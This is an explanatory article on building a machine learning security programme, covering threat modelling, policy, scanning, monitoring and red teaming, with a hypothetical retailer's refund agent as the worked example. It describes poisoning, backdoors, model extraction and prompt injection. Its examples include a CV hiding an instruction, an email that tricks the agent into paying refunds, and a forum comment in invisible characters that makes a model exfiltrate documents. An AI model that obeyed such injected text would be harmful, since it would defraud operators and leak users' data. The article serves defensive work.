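# The parts of a machine learning security programme: threat modelling, policy, scanning, monitoring and red teaming

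## What a machine learning security programme consists of

A machine learning security programme is the ongoing work by which an organisation protects its machine learning (ML) systems from people who want to steal, corrupt or misuse them. Its five components are threat modelling, policy, vulnerability scanning, monitoring with incident response, and red teaming. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would, is the best known of these, but NVIDIA's AI red team called it "a small part" of a functional ML security programme when it described its own framework in 2023.

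### The system and its life

A machine learning security programme has to protect more than the model. NVIDIA defines an ML system as anything that involves machine learning, together with the processes and systems that build the models. This includes web servers that host models, stores of training data, and programs that make decisions from a model's output. It also includes the people who build the system, run it and act on its results, since an attacker can exploit any of them.

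NVIDIA's team divides the life of a machine learning system into eight phases: first discussions, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end of life. The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has five: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. NVIDIA's finer division is more useful for asking what an attacker might want.

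During data collection, attackers try to get their own material into the training set. They can do this because a large dataset is often a list of labels and links to other people's servers, and no single party controls what those servers hold, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST. During processing, attackers can target the tools that filter and label the data. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a 2025 Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, warns that companies often build such tools in-house without robust security. During training, attackers can use the expensive computers to mine cryptocurrency, or target the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. During evaluation, attackers who have already tampered with the model need the tests to miss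 the tampering.

Most attackers encounter the system only after deployment. They may want to make it give wrong answers, extract private data, copy the model, or use the tools the model can operate. They also want to evade monitoring, and the monitoring logs can be worth stealing because they contain users' text. When the system is retired, attackers can still steal any data or models the organisation forgot to delete. One of ETSI's thirteen principles covers the disposal of data and models.

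Each phase depends on the one before it, so a break-in at one tends to spread to the others. NVIDIA's team therefore recommends separate access privileges for each phase, so that an intruder in the data store doesn't automatically gain access to the production model.

### The attacks

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong, often in a way that wouldn't look odd to a person. Researchers have used this kind of attack to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

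Poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or changes training samples (data poisoning) or changes the model's parameters directly (model poisoning). The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over the training process. The real cases they list, which include Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and mass mailings aimed at Gmail's spam filter, all involved systems that kept learning from what the public sent them.

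Attackers usually need only the ability to query a model to attempt model extraction or membership inference. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries to work out the model's architecture or parameters, or to build a working imitation. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, but researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models through queries alone, and even partial knowledge helps an attacker prepare stronger attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

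Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the text is in material the model reads for a task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Indirect injection often harms the model's own user. The damage can be greater when the model is part of an agent, meaning it has tools that let it act as well as reply.

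Another threat is ordinary software compromise, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to conventional security taxonomies but NVIDIA's team takes very seriously. MLflow, a tool for managing ML experiments and models, has no authentication by default, so anyone who starts an MLflow server may be opening that machine to takeover. Data scientists also often start Jupyter servers, on which they write and run code, with authentication switched off, and an attacker who finds one doesn't need to know anything about machine learning.

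### What separates machine learning from ordinary software

When security engineers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually reproduce it, fix it, test the fix and move on. Several properties of ML systems disrupt this routine.

The same prompt can produce different responses at different times, so a test that passes a few times proves less than it would for ordinary code. If an email containing injected instructions works once in a hundred tries, the probability that twenty independent trials all come out clean is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. A tester would need 299 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once, while an attacker can easily send more emails. These figures cover only one wording of one attack, and no sample of test inputs can rule out that a different, carefully made input would succeed.

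Grzelak and colleagues conclude that automated testing loses some of its value for AI, while red teaming and other ways of discovering and containing new attacks become more important. This is slightly at odds with the NVIDIA team's description of red teaming as a "small part" of a programme. Both can be true if red teaming takes up little of the programme but does something the other parts cannot.

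Another difference is that data can act like code. Changing the training data can alter a model's behaviour as much as changing a program's code alters the program, but the habits that protect code (a colleague reviews each change, automatic tests run on it) do not carry over to a dataset with billions of entries. Some model file formats are also dangerous because they can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. A running language model has no firm line between the developer's instructions and the text the developer wants processed. As David C explains, the model only ever predicts the "next token", the next fragment of text.

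This is why David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, and he thinks there is a good chance that it never will. Detectors and special training make a successful attack less likely, but not impossible.

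Vassilev and colleagues argue that defences against attacks on ML are mostly empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and that the algorithms in wide use lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can offer. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. I think this result needs careful interpretation, since such a prompt can exist without being easy to find.

 

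Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before deployment, because it can close many routes and make attacking take more resources than most attackers will commit.

Other weaknesses in an ML system are easier to fix. Developers can replace the risky file formats with Safetensors, which holds only weights and descriptive data, and can require a login for an MLflow server. For the harder ones, an organisation has to rely on controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or reveal an attack, such as access rules, filters and logs. The risk that remains with the controls in place is called residual risk. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model. A tester can supply evidence for deciding whether to use one, but usually has no authority to make the decision.

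### The five components

Threat modelling means working out, before or during design, what someone could attack, how, and with what effect. Policy is the set of binding rules on how an organisation's people build, release, use and supervise ML systems, and on who may grant exceptions. Vulnerability scanning is automated, repeatable checking for known kinds of flaw. It includes artefact scanning, which checks files (including stored models), packages and servers, and model probing, in which a tool sends a running model a fixed set of test inputs and scores the replies.

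Monitoring means collecting and examining records from a running system to detect attacks or misuse. In incident response, which follows detection, staff contain the attack or failure, investigate it, repair the damage and report it. Red teaming is a goal-directed attack on one's own system by people or tools that adapt to what they find.

The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, "often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system. A fixed list of hostile prompts could count as red teaming under that definition. Under the narrower definition, which requires testers to adapt, using the list is model probing, and a company that runs it every night is using a scanner.

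| Component | Question it answers | Input | Output | When it runs | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | What could someone attack, and how bad would it be? | Designs, an inventory of assets, knowledge of attackers | Ranked threats and the controls to meet them | At design and after major changes | Engineers with a security specialist |
| Policy | What must every system satisfy, and who may grant an exception? | Laws, threat models, tolerance for risk, past incidents | Rules, named owners, release gates (conditions for deployment) | Always in force, with periodic revision | Governance and compliance staff, management |
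| Vulnerability scanning | Does the system have flaws of a known kind? | Files, servers, a running model, lists of known flaws | Findings, often with a severity | On each change and on a schedule | Security or platform engineers, mostly through automation |
| Monitoring and incident response | Is an attack under way, and what should staff do about it? | Logs of inputs, outputs, access and tool use | Alerts, contained incidents, reports | Continuously after deployment | Detection and response staff |
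| Red teaming | Can a determined attacker reach a particular goal? | A goal, a scope, access, knowledge of real attacks | Working attack paths, findings, a trial of the defenders | Before major releases and at intervals | Offensive security staff and ML researchers |

A finding is a weakness discovered and recorded through any of the programme's components. Remediation means removing the cause of the weakness or reducing its effect, then checking that the fix worked. The engineers who own the system usually do this work, so a programme can produce findings faster than anyone fixes them.

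### Where organisations draw the boundary

Few organisations use exactly these five headings. NVIDIA's framework has governance, risk and compliance at the top, where the company sets its security requirements and tracks technical, reputational and compliance risks. The development lifecycle is at the bottom, and four assessment phases run across it: reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse.

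Every problem fits somewhere in the grid, and some fit in two places. For example, if a developer passes a language model's output straight to Python's exec or eval, which run text as code, a prompt injection exploits both the model and the surrounding program. Part of the defence is ordinary input validation. NVIDIA's team thinks existing offensive security staff can handle reconnaissance and technical flaws, ML researchers can handle the model's own weaknesses, and responsible-AI teams can handle harm and abuse. It prefers to have them all on the same team or on neighbouring ones.

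In the Google paper, Grzelak and colleagues divide security assurance, the work of verifying that a company's protections operate as intended, into four functions that teams perform: vulnerability management, detection and response, threat intelligence, and red teaming. These functions inform one another and feed into remediation. Threat intelligence, the study of outside attackers and their methods, is a separate function at Google, whereas in the five-part scheme it is an input to threat modelling, monitoring and red teaming. The paper advises developers to do threat modelling and to keep an inventory of assets. It leaves out security policy and compliance, risk assessment and risk management, which a footnote describes as closely related fields.

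Official bodies define the scope differently. ETSI's principles include staff awareness, documentation and communication with users. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until the end of January 2026, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attacks that use AI. Only the first of those topics corresponds to an ML security programme.

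These differences matter mainly when someone compares budgets. If two companies employ the same number of red teamers, red teaming will look like a larger share of the work at the one that counts only assurance functions than at the one that also counts its policy staff.

### An example: the support agent

A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to answer customer email. The retailer downloaded an openly available language model, trained it further on old support conversations, and runs it on its own servers. When an email arrives, the software around the model combines it with the retailer's standing instructions. The model can then search a knowledge base of return rules, product manuals and notes on solved cases, which support staff add to every week. It can also write a reply and call a refund tool, which takes an order number and an amount and sends the money through the retailer's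 payment system. Logs record each email, the documents retrieved, the model's output and every tool call.

Nearly all the attacks described above are possible here. The downloaded model file could contain malicious code, or a backdoor from an earlier owner. The old conversations contain personal details that someone might extract through patient questioning. Anyone who can add a false note to the knowledge base can influence the answers many customers receive.

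An attacker's shortest route is the inbox, because anyone can write to it. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a language model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the agent could not use the refund tool while processing a stranger's email, because no retailer would let a stranger operate that tool. But this retailer built the agent to pay refunds in response to strangers' emails. If an injected instruction succeeds, the payment system will receive a correctly formatted request from an authorised account.

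## Threat modelling: deciding what to defend and against whom

The retailer could have used threat modelling to find the route from its inbox to its refund tool before anyone wrote the agent's code. The rest of the programme depends on threat modelling, because it helps a team decide which flaws a scanner should look for and which goals a red team should pursue. Grzelak and colleagues recommend it as a way to learn where security spending will do the most good.

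*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure as drawing the system, identifying threats to it, choosing countermeasures, and then checking for anything missing. The retailer's engineers follow it by listing the assets, drawing the data flows between them, and marking the trust boundaries. They then list the threats at each boundary, state what access and aims each attacker would have, rank the threats, and give each one a control and an owner.

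### Drawing the system

The asset inventory comes first. Grzelak and colleagues suggest one central record of data, models, controls and systems, with the purpose of each. The retailer's list would include the model's weights, the old support conversations, the standing instructions, the knowledge base, the order records, the logs, the servers, and the payment account behind the refund tool. The weights are one of the less valuable items, and a thief would rather have the payment account. Anyone can download the model the retailer started from, and the retailer's own version is sensitive mainly because it may have memorised details from customers' conversations.

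The engineers then draw a data flow diagram. By convention, rectangles stand for outsiders, circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for stores of data, and arrows for data moving between them. Here, emails go from the customer to the model, and notes go from support staff to the knowledge base and then to the model. The model's output goes to the customer or to the refund tool.

A trust boundary, which engineers draw as a dashed line, marks a point where privileges change, so that someone on the far side can do more, such as write data or run software. With a language model, the diagram needs a boundary between the model and the refund tool as well as one at the inbox. A stranger's message may still influence the model when it calls the tool, so it is a mistake to treat everything behind the inbox as the company's own. Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the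 Black Hat security conference, similarly recommend assuming that an attacker may control any agent's model and choosing its tools accordingly.

Their talk also sorts applications into levels of autonomy, which helps in judging how much of an agent a diagram can capture. A simple language model application is at level 0. At level 1, the application makes a fixed chain of calls, and its designers know the entire flow of data in advance. The support agent is past level 1 because the model chooses whether to search, reply or pay. Its engineers therefore have to draw every tool call the model could make after reading an email, including those they never expect.

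People belong in the diagram too. Suppose the retailer requires a staff member to approve large refunds. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target, since they can deceive, bribe or threaten the overseer. A more ordinary problem for the retailer is that the approver may rely on a summary written by the agent, which the attacker's email may already have influenced. An arrow from the model to the approver makes this visible, and the fix is to show the approver the order record as well.

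### Listing the threats

Microsoft's engineers used to ask people to look at a diagram and brainstorm threats, but the company found that this "works a lot better with some structure". It teaches STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. Participants take each element of the diagram in turn and go through the categories that apply to it (Microsoft, 2012). The definitions in this table follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

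| Category | Meaning | At the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger writes as a real customer and quotes that customer's order number |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Someone edits a return rule in the knowledge base |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | A customer denies having asked to cancel an order, and the logs can't settle it |
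| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | The agent quotes one customer's case in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Thousands of long emails block the queue |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one shouldn't have | Text in an email makes the agent pay a refund that its sender could never authorise |

Prompt injection fits several of these rows, because the email impersonates the retailer, interferes with the model's task and lets its sender use the refund tool. The choice of row matters little as long as someone writes the threat down. A more serious weakness is that the categories are general, so an engineer who has never heard of membership inference won't think of it just from seeing "information disclosure" on the checklist.

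MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, helps with threat modelling. It is maintained by the American research organisation MITRE and groups techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point in the attack. Two tactics are specific to AI. One covers the attacker's access to the model, from sending queries to holding the weights, and the other covers preparations such as training an imitation model to practise on. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* identifies these two tactics as the part of ATLAS with no equivalent in a threat model for ordinary networks.

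Some of the techniques in ATLAS have not been used in real attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique now has a maturity grade for the evidence behind it, and "feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a website filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The retailer's engineers can use the full catalogue to find threats and the grades to help rank them.

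NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. These stages put the steps of an attack on a particular application in order, which neither STRIDE nor ATLAS does. For agents, the framework adds a loop in which an attacker uses one success to reach more data or tools. It assumes that prompt injection will sometimes work.

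NVIDIA's worked example is an application that answers questions from a database of documents. During recon, the attacker learns that the application also collects comments from a public forum. They poison the database by posting a comment that contains instructions in invisible characters. When another user asks about a related topic, the application retrieves the comment and the model follows the instructions, which is the hijack. The model packs internal documents into a web address and puts the address in its answer. The impact comes when the user's browser loads the address, which sends the documents to the attacker's server. The comment persists in the database, where later questions can trigger it again.

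At the retailer, the attacker could carry out recon by sending a few ordinary emails to learn whether software answers them and how it words a refusal. The poison is another email, containing the attacker's instructions. The hijack is the agent's call to the refund tool, and the impact is the payment. The attack could persist if an employee copied the poisoned email into a note on a solved case, because the agent would then read the instructions again while answering other customers.

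Working through the stages also shows that one of NVIDIA's recommended defences, checking that every tool call agrees with what the user originally asked for, wouldn't help here. That check protects a user from instructions in somebody else's document, but the support agent's user may be the attacker. If the attacker asks for a refund, a fraudulent payment agrees with the request. The retailer has to compare the call with something the sender can't alter, such as the warehouse's record of returned goods. For the impact stage, NVIDIA recommends an automated policy check before any sensitive action, which could include this comparison.

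An attacker must get through every stage of a route, so if the retailer halves the chance of success at one stage and the others stay the same, it halves the chance that an attack by that route succeeds. But the attacker needs only one route that works, so the retailer gains little from a well-defended inbox if anyone can edit the knowledge base. *The Threats To Our Products*, a Microsoft article that sets out the STRIDE categories, makes an older form of this argument, that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link.

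### Describing the attacker

A threat model also has to describe the attacker. Research on machine learning security usually describes attackers by what they know, what they can change or observe, and what they want. For example, someone trying to steal a refund by email knows their own order number and suspects that a model reads the messages. They can send emails and see the replies, and they want money.

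Some evasion attacks need the model's weights. An attacker who has them can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the model's output, and use the gradients to construct text that makes the agent approve a claim it would otherwise refuse. Researchers call this level of access white-box access. An attacker who can only send inputs, and perhaps see the outputs, has black-box access. Much of the research assumes more access than most real systems seem to give.

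Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) set out to measure that gap in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023 they ran an anonymous 43-question survey of people who worked with AI in industry, recruited through social media, professional Slack groups and personal contacts. They received 271 responses, 201 of them complete. They asked who outside the company could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied kinds of attack.

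All six were possible somewhere in the sample, but only 4.1 per cent of participants reported the access that white-box evasion requires, against 34.6 per cent for black-box evasion. Most of the black-box evasion papers in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of participants allowed a number in that range. It was far more common to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. In poisoning research, the attacker typically altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, whereas companies tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none.

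Other results were less comforting. Nearly half of the participants (48.1 per cent) took models from third parties and trained them further, as the retailer did, which exposes them to anything an earlier owner put in the model. The researchers also found no significant correlation between participants' knowledge of AI security and how much access their systems gave outsiders.

These figures show how many systems permit each kind of attack, so the 4.1 per cent for white-box evasion is not the share of attacks that use it. They also depend on what participants, mostly at companies in Europe and North America, knew and chose to report, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. They call the result a "momentary picture", and it dates from mid-2023. It records access to data, models and outputs, so it is little help in assessing tools like the retailer's.

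*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the best-known source on what attackers do, argues that real attackers get past ML systems by simple means. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

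The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the researchers examined only pages that left the detector uncertain. A very effective evasion attack would leave it confident and wrong, so the page would never have reached the experts' queue. Incident databases have a similar gap, since victims can't report an attack they didn't notice. In its slides, the team answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers have been firmer in claiming that real attackers don't. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, cites this claim as a reason why costly defences against gradient attacks may be poor value, but adds no new observations of attackers.

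The economic part of the argument seems stronger. Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the cheapest method that achieves their aim, and they think researchers measure cost badly. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers studying attacks usually count queries instead, which leaves out the time people spend thinking between them. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first.

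Red teams have the same trouble with attackers. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should develop as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. They write that AI red teams place little emphasis on practical threat modelling, and point to teams that test only the model, leave the threat model implicit, overlook easier ways to reach the same end, and pursue small gains in attack success rate. None of the 99 papers on AI red teaming in the literature review they draw on reported a pre-engagement stage, when a red team and its host would normally settle the scope and the threat model.

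That evidence covers only published work. A company's internal red team may agree on a threat model every time and never publish it, and an academic who wants to know whether an attack is possible at all has less need to model a realistic attacker. But the complaint about easier routes does apply to the retailer. A customer who wants an undeserved refund may not need prompt injection, because they can claim that the parcel never came.

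### Ranking the threats and assigning them

Invented figures show why the refund attack belongs above the evasion attack. Suppose an undeserved refund is worth £60 and an injected email works once in a hundred tries, as in the earlier example. Each email is then worth 60p on average, far more than it costs to send. If stealing the weights costs £5,000 in time and tools, the thief needs 84 refunds to cover the theft, even if every email works from then on. Someone who has broken into the retailer's servers to copy the weights may well be able to reach the refund tool directly.

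In the table below, the retailer's engineers have scored likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. The retailer and the scores are invented.

| Rank | Threat | What the attacker needs | Likelihood × harm | Main control | Handed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email contains instructions that make the agent refund goods the sender keeps | An order and an email account | 4 × 4 = 16 | A check against the returns record, outside the model, with a cap on payments | Red teaming, to try to beat the check; payments engineer |
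| 2 | An email makes the agent reveal another customer's details | An email account | 3 × 4 = 12 | Removing personal details from notes on solved cases | Model probing before each release; knowledge base editor |
| 3 | A customer lies about a missing parcel, with no injection | An order | 5 × 2 = 10 | The courier's delivery record | Monitoring, for repeat claimants; fraud team |
| 4 | A false note in the knowledge base misleads many customers | A staff account, or text that staff will copy | 2 × 4 = 8 | A second person's approval for each note | Policy; head of support |
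| 5 | The downloaded model file runs malicious code | Control of a file the retailer downloads | 1 × 5 = 5 | A safe file format and a verified source | Artefact scanning; platform engineer |
| 6 | Someone with the retailer's weights computes text that forces a refund | A stolen copy of the weights | 1 × 4 = 4 | Access rules for the weights, plus the check in row 1 | Artefact scanning of the servers; platform engineer |

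The last column names the component that works on each threat first and the person responsible for the control. Most of the threats need more than one component. For example, monitoring staff should watch refund totals even if the red team fails to beat the check, and policy staff have to decide how high the cap should be.

Small changes in the scores could alter much of this order. If one engineer persuades the others to raise the likelihood of a malicious model file from 1 to 2, its score doubles to 10 and it ties with the lying customers for third place. Multiplying the scores also treats a rare disaster as equal to a frequent nuisance, and a small company that couldn't survive the disaster might reasonably reject that.

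There is a firmer case for ranking the refund email above the stolen weights. Both attacks end in the same payment, so the harm is equal, and anyone who has the weights must still send an email to use them. The weights might make each email more likely to succeed, which would start to matter if the retailer installed a filter that stopped cruder attempts.

An intermediate case arises because the original model is public. An attacker who guesses which model the retailer used can compute text against the public version and hope that it also works on the retailer's, without stealing anything. It is best to treat this as a more skilful form of the attack in row 1, and the check against the returns record works the same way however the attacker composed the email.

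### Where threat models go wrong

A threat model contains only the threats its participants thought of. Checklists and catalogues help them think of more, but only kinds of attack that somebody has already described. The growth of ATLAS gives a rough idea of how much a catalogue can miss. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 entries in all. CyberDefenders put the total at about 170 for the May 2026 release. Some of the new entries surely describe old attacks in finer detail, but engineers who worked through the catalogue in September would have had to think of the rest themselves.

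Threat models also go out of date, and an agent's does so quickly because anything the agent reads could influence anything it can do. The support agent reads two sources that an outsider might influence, emails and the knowledge base, and can search, reply and refund, which makes six combinations of source and action to consider. If the retailer connects the courier's tracking system, which might take a developer an afternoon, the agent can also read delivery comments and change delivery addresses. There are then twelve combinations, and one of them lets whoever writes a delivery comment redirect a parcel. A copy of the agent built for testing needs its own diagram, since its tools may reach real systems.

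The rankings depend on judgement. The retailer can learn from surveys like that of Grosse and colleagues which kinds of access are common, but it has no figures for how many people will try to trick a refund agent this year. Its engineers can at least write down the reason for each score, so that a later reviewer can dispute specific reasons.

The usual reply to all three complaints is that organisations should revise their threat models regularly and draw on threat intelligence. Grzelak and colleagues recommend periodic reviews with the teams that build the products. Sinha and colleagues recommend updating profiles of likely attackers often, using new intelligence and the system's own records.

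Threat intelligence has improved. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and that its latest project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also helped to produce a first rapid-response report, a format for analysing new incidents quickly. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent, onto ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, so blocking one may disrupt several attacks.

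These sources don't show whether revision leads to fewer successful attacks. Cunningham and Dotter count what the project produced, which shows that up-to-date material exists. Grzelak and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues recommend frequent revision as good practice but don't compare organisations that revise with organisations that don't. Microsoft's remark about brainstorming is based on teaching experience and concerns structure more than revision. The case for revising is strongest for the problem of ageing, where it hardly needs an experiment, because a diagram without the courier's system cannot contain the threat that system brings. The case is weaker for the problem of imagination, since somebody must suffer an attack or a researcher must think of it before it can appear in any catalogue. For the rankings, intelligence about attacks on other companies helps only as far as those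 companies resemble the retailer.

A yearly review would probably come too late for the retailer, because its agent could gain a new tool in any week. The retailer would do better to reopen the threat model whenever someone proposes a new tool, data source or privilege for the agent, and to use scheduled reviews to cover developments outside the company.

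## Security policy: rules, ownership and release gates

The threat model left the retailer with decisions that its engineers shouldn't make alone, such as how much the agent may refund without human approval. A security policy turns these decisions into binding rules and names the people responsible for them.

### Four kinds of policy

Acceptable-use rules cover what staff may do with AI tools at work. For example, the retailer could forbid support staff from pasting customers' details into any chatbot it hasn't approved. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, a report for the security training company SANS, found that 41 per cent of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39 per cent used it informally with no policy. Chris Cochran, SANS's vice president of AI security, argues in the report that total bans drive AI use out of sight, where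 it is harder to manage. He recommends that a company name an owner, list its AI tools, write a one-page policy, brief the team and reassess after 90 days.

Engineering standards govern how people build and run systems. One ETSI provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires. At the retailer, for example, the agent's account with the payment system could be allowed only to refund existing orders.

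Release gates set the conditions for deployment. For example, the retailer might deploy the agent only after staff have shown that they can switch off the refund tool quickly.

Rules for exceptions and accountability set out who owns each system, who may waive a rule, and for how long. The refund cap shows why ownership matters. A limit of £100 per refund doesn't stop an attacker from collecting many refunds by sending a thousand emails. A limit of £5,000 per day restricts the total loss, but once an attacker has used it up, honest customers have to wait for their money. Because somebody has to weigh fraud against customer service, the retailer's policy makes the head of payments the owner of both limits, and an engineer who wants to raise either one for the Christmas season needs that person's approval.

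### From a sentence to a blocked file

Python's pickle is a risky model format because it stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, which can include code. Files saved with PyTorch, a popular ML library, often contain pickles. NVIDIA suggests blocking pickles everywhere outside development and converting production models to a format less prone to code execution, such as ONNX. NVIDIA calls this a compromise. Avoiding pickles altogether would be ideal, but this rule lets researchers keep using them without exposing more sensitive environments.

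At the retailer, the security lead drafts the rule with the platform engineer, who knows which models it would affect, and the head of engineering issues it. The rule reads: "No model file containing a pickle may enter the production model store, and production servers may load models only from that store." Without the second half, someone could get round the first by copying a file straight to a server.

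The check runs automatically when someone uploads a model, so the rule works even if people forget it. An artefact scanner examines the file's contents, since the file name may not reveal a pickle. If the scanner finds one, the store rejects the upload, and the engineer converts the model to another format and tries again.

Suppose one model uses an operation that the converter can't handle. NVIDIA says an asset should ideally fall short of company standards only when management has filed and approved an exception. The retailer's platform engineer can therefore request an exception but not grant one. The head of engineering can grant it for 90 days if the model runs on an isolated server with no access to customer data or the payment account.

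ETSI has a similar provision for models and components that are poorly documented or secured. An organisation that uses one must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because there was no other supplier. It must also assess the risk, have mitigating controls and share the documentation with the system's users, which goes further than most internal exception procedures would.

The retailer keeps the scan result, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file before and after conversion, and any exception with its reason, approver and expiry date. If researchers later discover a malicious model file, the retailer can search these records for the file's hash and find out within minutes whether it ever used the file.

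The rule still leaves two gaps. First, converting a model doesn't remove a backdoor, because conversion preserves the weights that contain it. Second, ETSI separately requires non-public training data to stay in the training and development environments, so the retailer's old support conversations would be in the one place where pickles may still run. It would be safer to convert a downloaded model on a separate machine that holds no data before bringing it into development.

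### A release gate for the support agent

The release gate below uses evidence from every part of the programme. Its numbers are invented, except for the 299 trials, which come from the earlier calculation for an attack that works once in a hundred tries.

| Component | Evidence required | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A diagram and ranking that include every current tool, data source and privilege | A threat scoring 10 or more has no control or no owner |
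| Policy | The approved refund limits and a list of exceptions in force | An exception has expired, or nobody owns the agent |
| Artefact scanning | Results for the model file, software packages and servers | A production file contains a pickle without an exception, or has changed since the scan |
| Model probing | Results of every run of 20 known injection emails, each sent 299 times | Any email produces a payment that neither the returns record nor the courier's record supports |
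| Monitoring and incident response | A drill with a planted fraudulent refund | Staff take more than 15 minutes to notice it and switch off the refund tool |
| Red teaming | A report from testers who did not build the agent and spent a week seeking undeserved refunds | A route past the payment checks still works on a retest |

The condition for model probing concerns payments. The payment checks are ordinary code outside the model, so it is reasonable to demand that they never fail. Requiring that the model never obey an injected instruction would be simpler, but no complete fix for prompt injection exists. The 20 emails make 5,980 trials in all, and an agent that obeyed an injected instruction only once in a thousand trials would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing them all. The retailer would either never release the agent or get used to waiving that requirement.

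The gate requires the results of every run because developers could otherwise repeat a test until the agent passes. An agent that pays out one time in a hundred when sent a particular email has a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials of that email without paying out. If its developers can run the full test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40 per cent.

When the evidence is complete, the head of payments signs a statement accepting the residual risk. The security lead may hold the release, and only the managing director may overrule that decision and must do so in writing. Without this rule, a product manager with a launch date to meet could treat the table as advice.

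The retailer also has to decide which changes require the agent to pass the release gate again. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. For the retailer, a new model, a new set of standing instructions or any change that reopens the threat model would count as major. A new return rule in the knowledge base would not, because support staff add notes every week and a second person already approves each one.

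In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommended a similar gate in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment. Work should start, or resume after a stop, only once the organisation's leaders are satisfied.

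Developers of the most capable models add another trigger for stronger security in their own safety frameworks. They commit to strengthening security, which may include tighter protection of the weights, if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. This trigger can apply even when nobody has found a new weakness.

### What outside rules ask for

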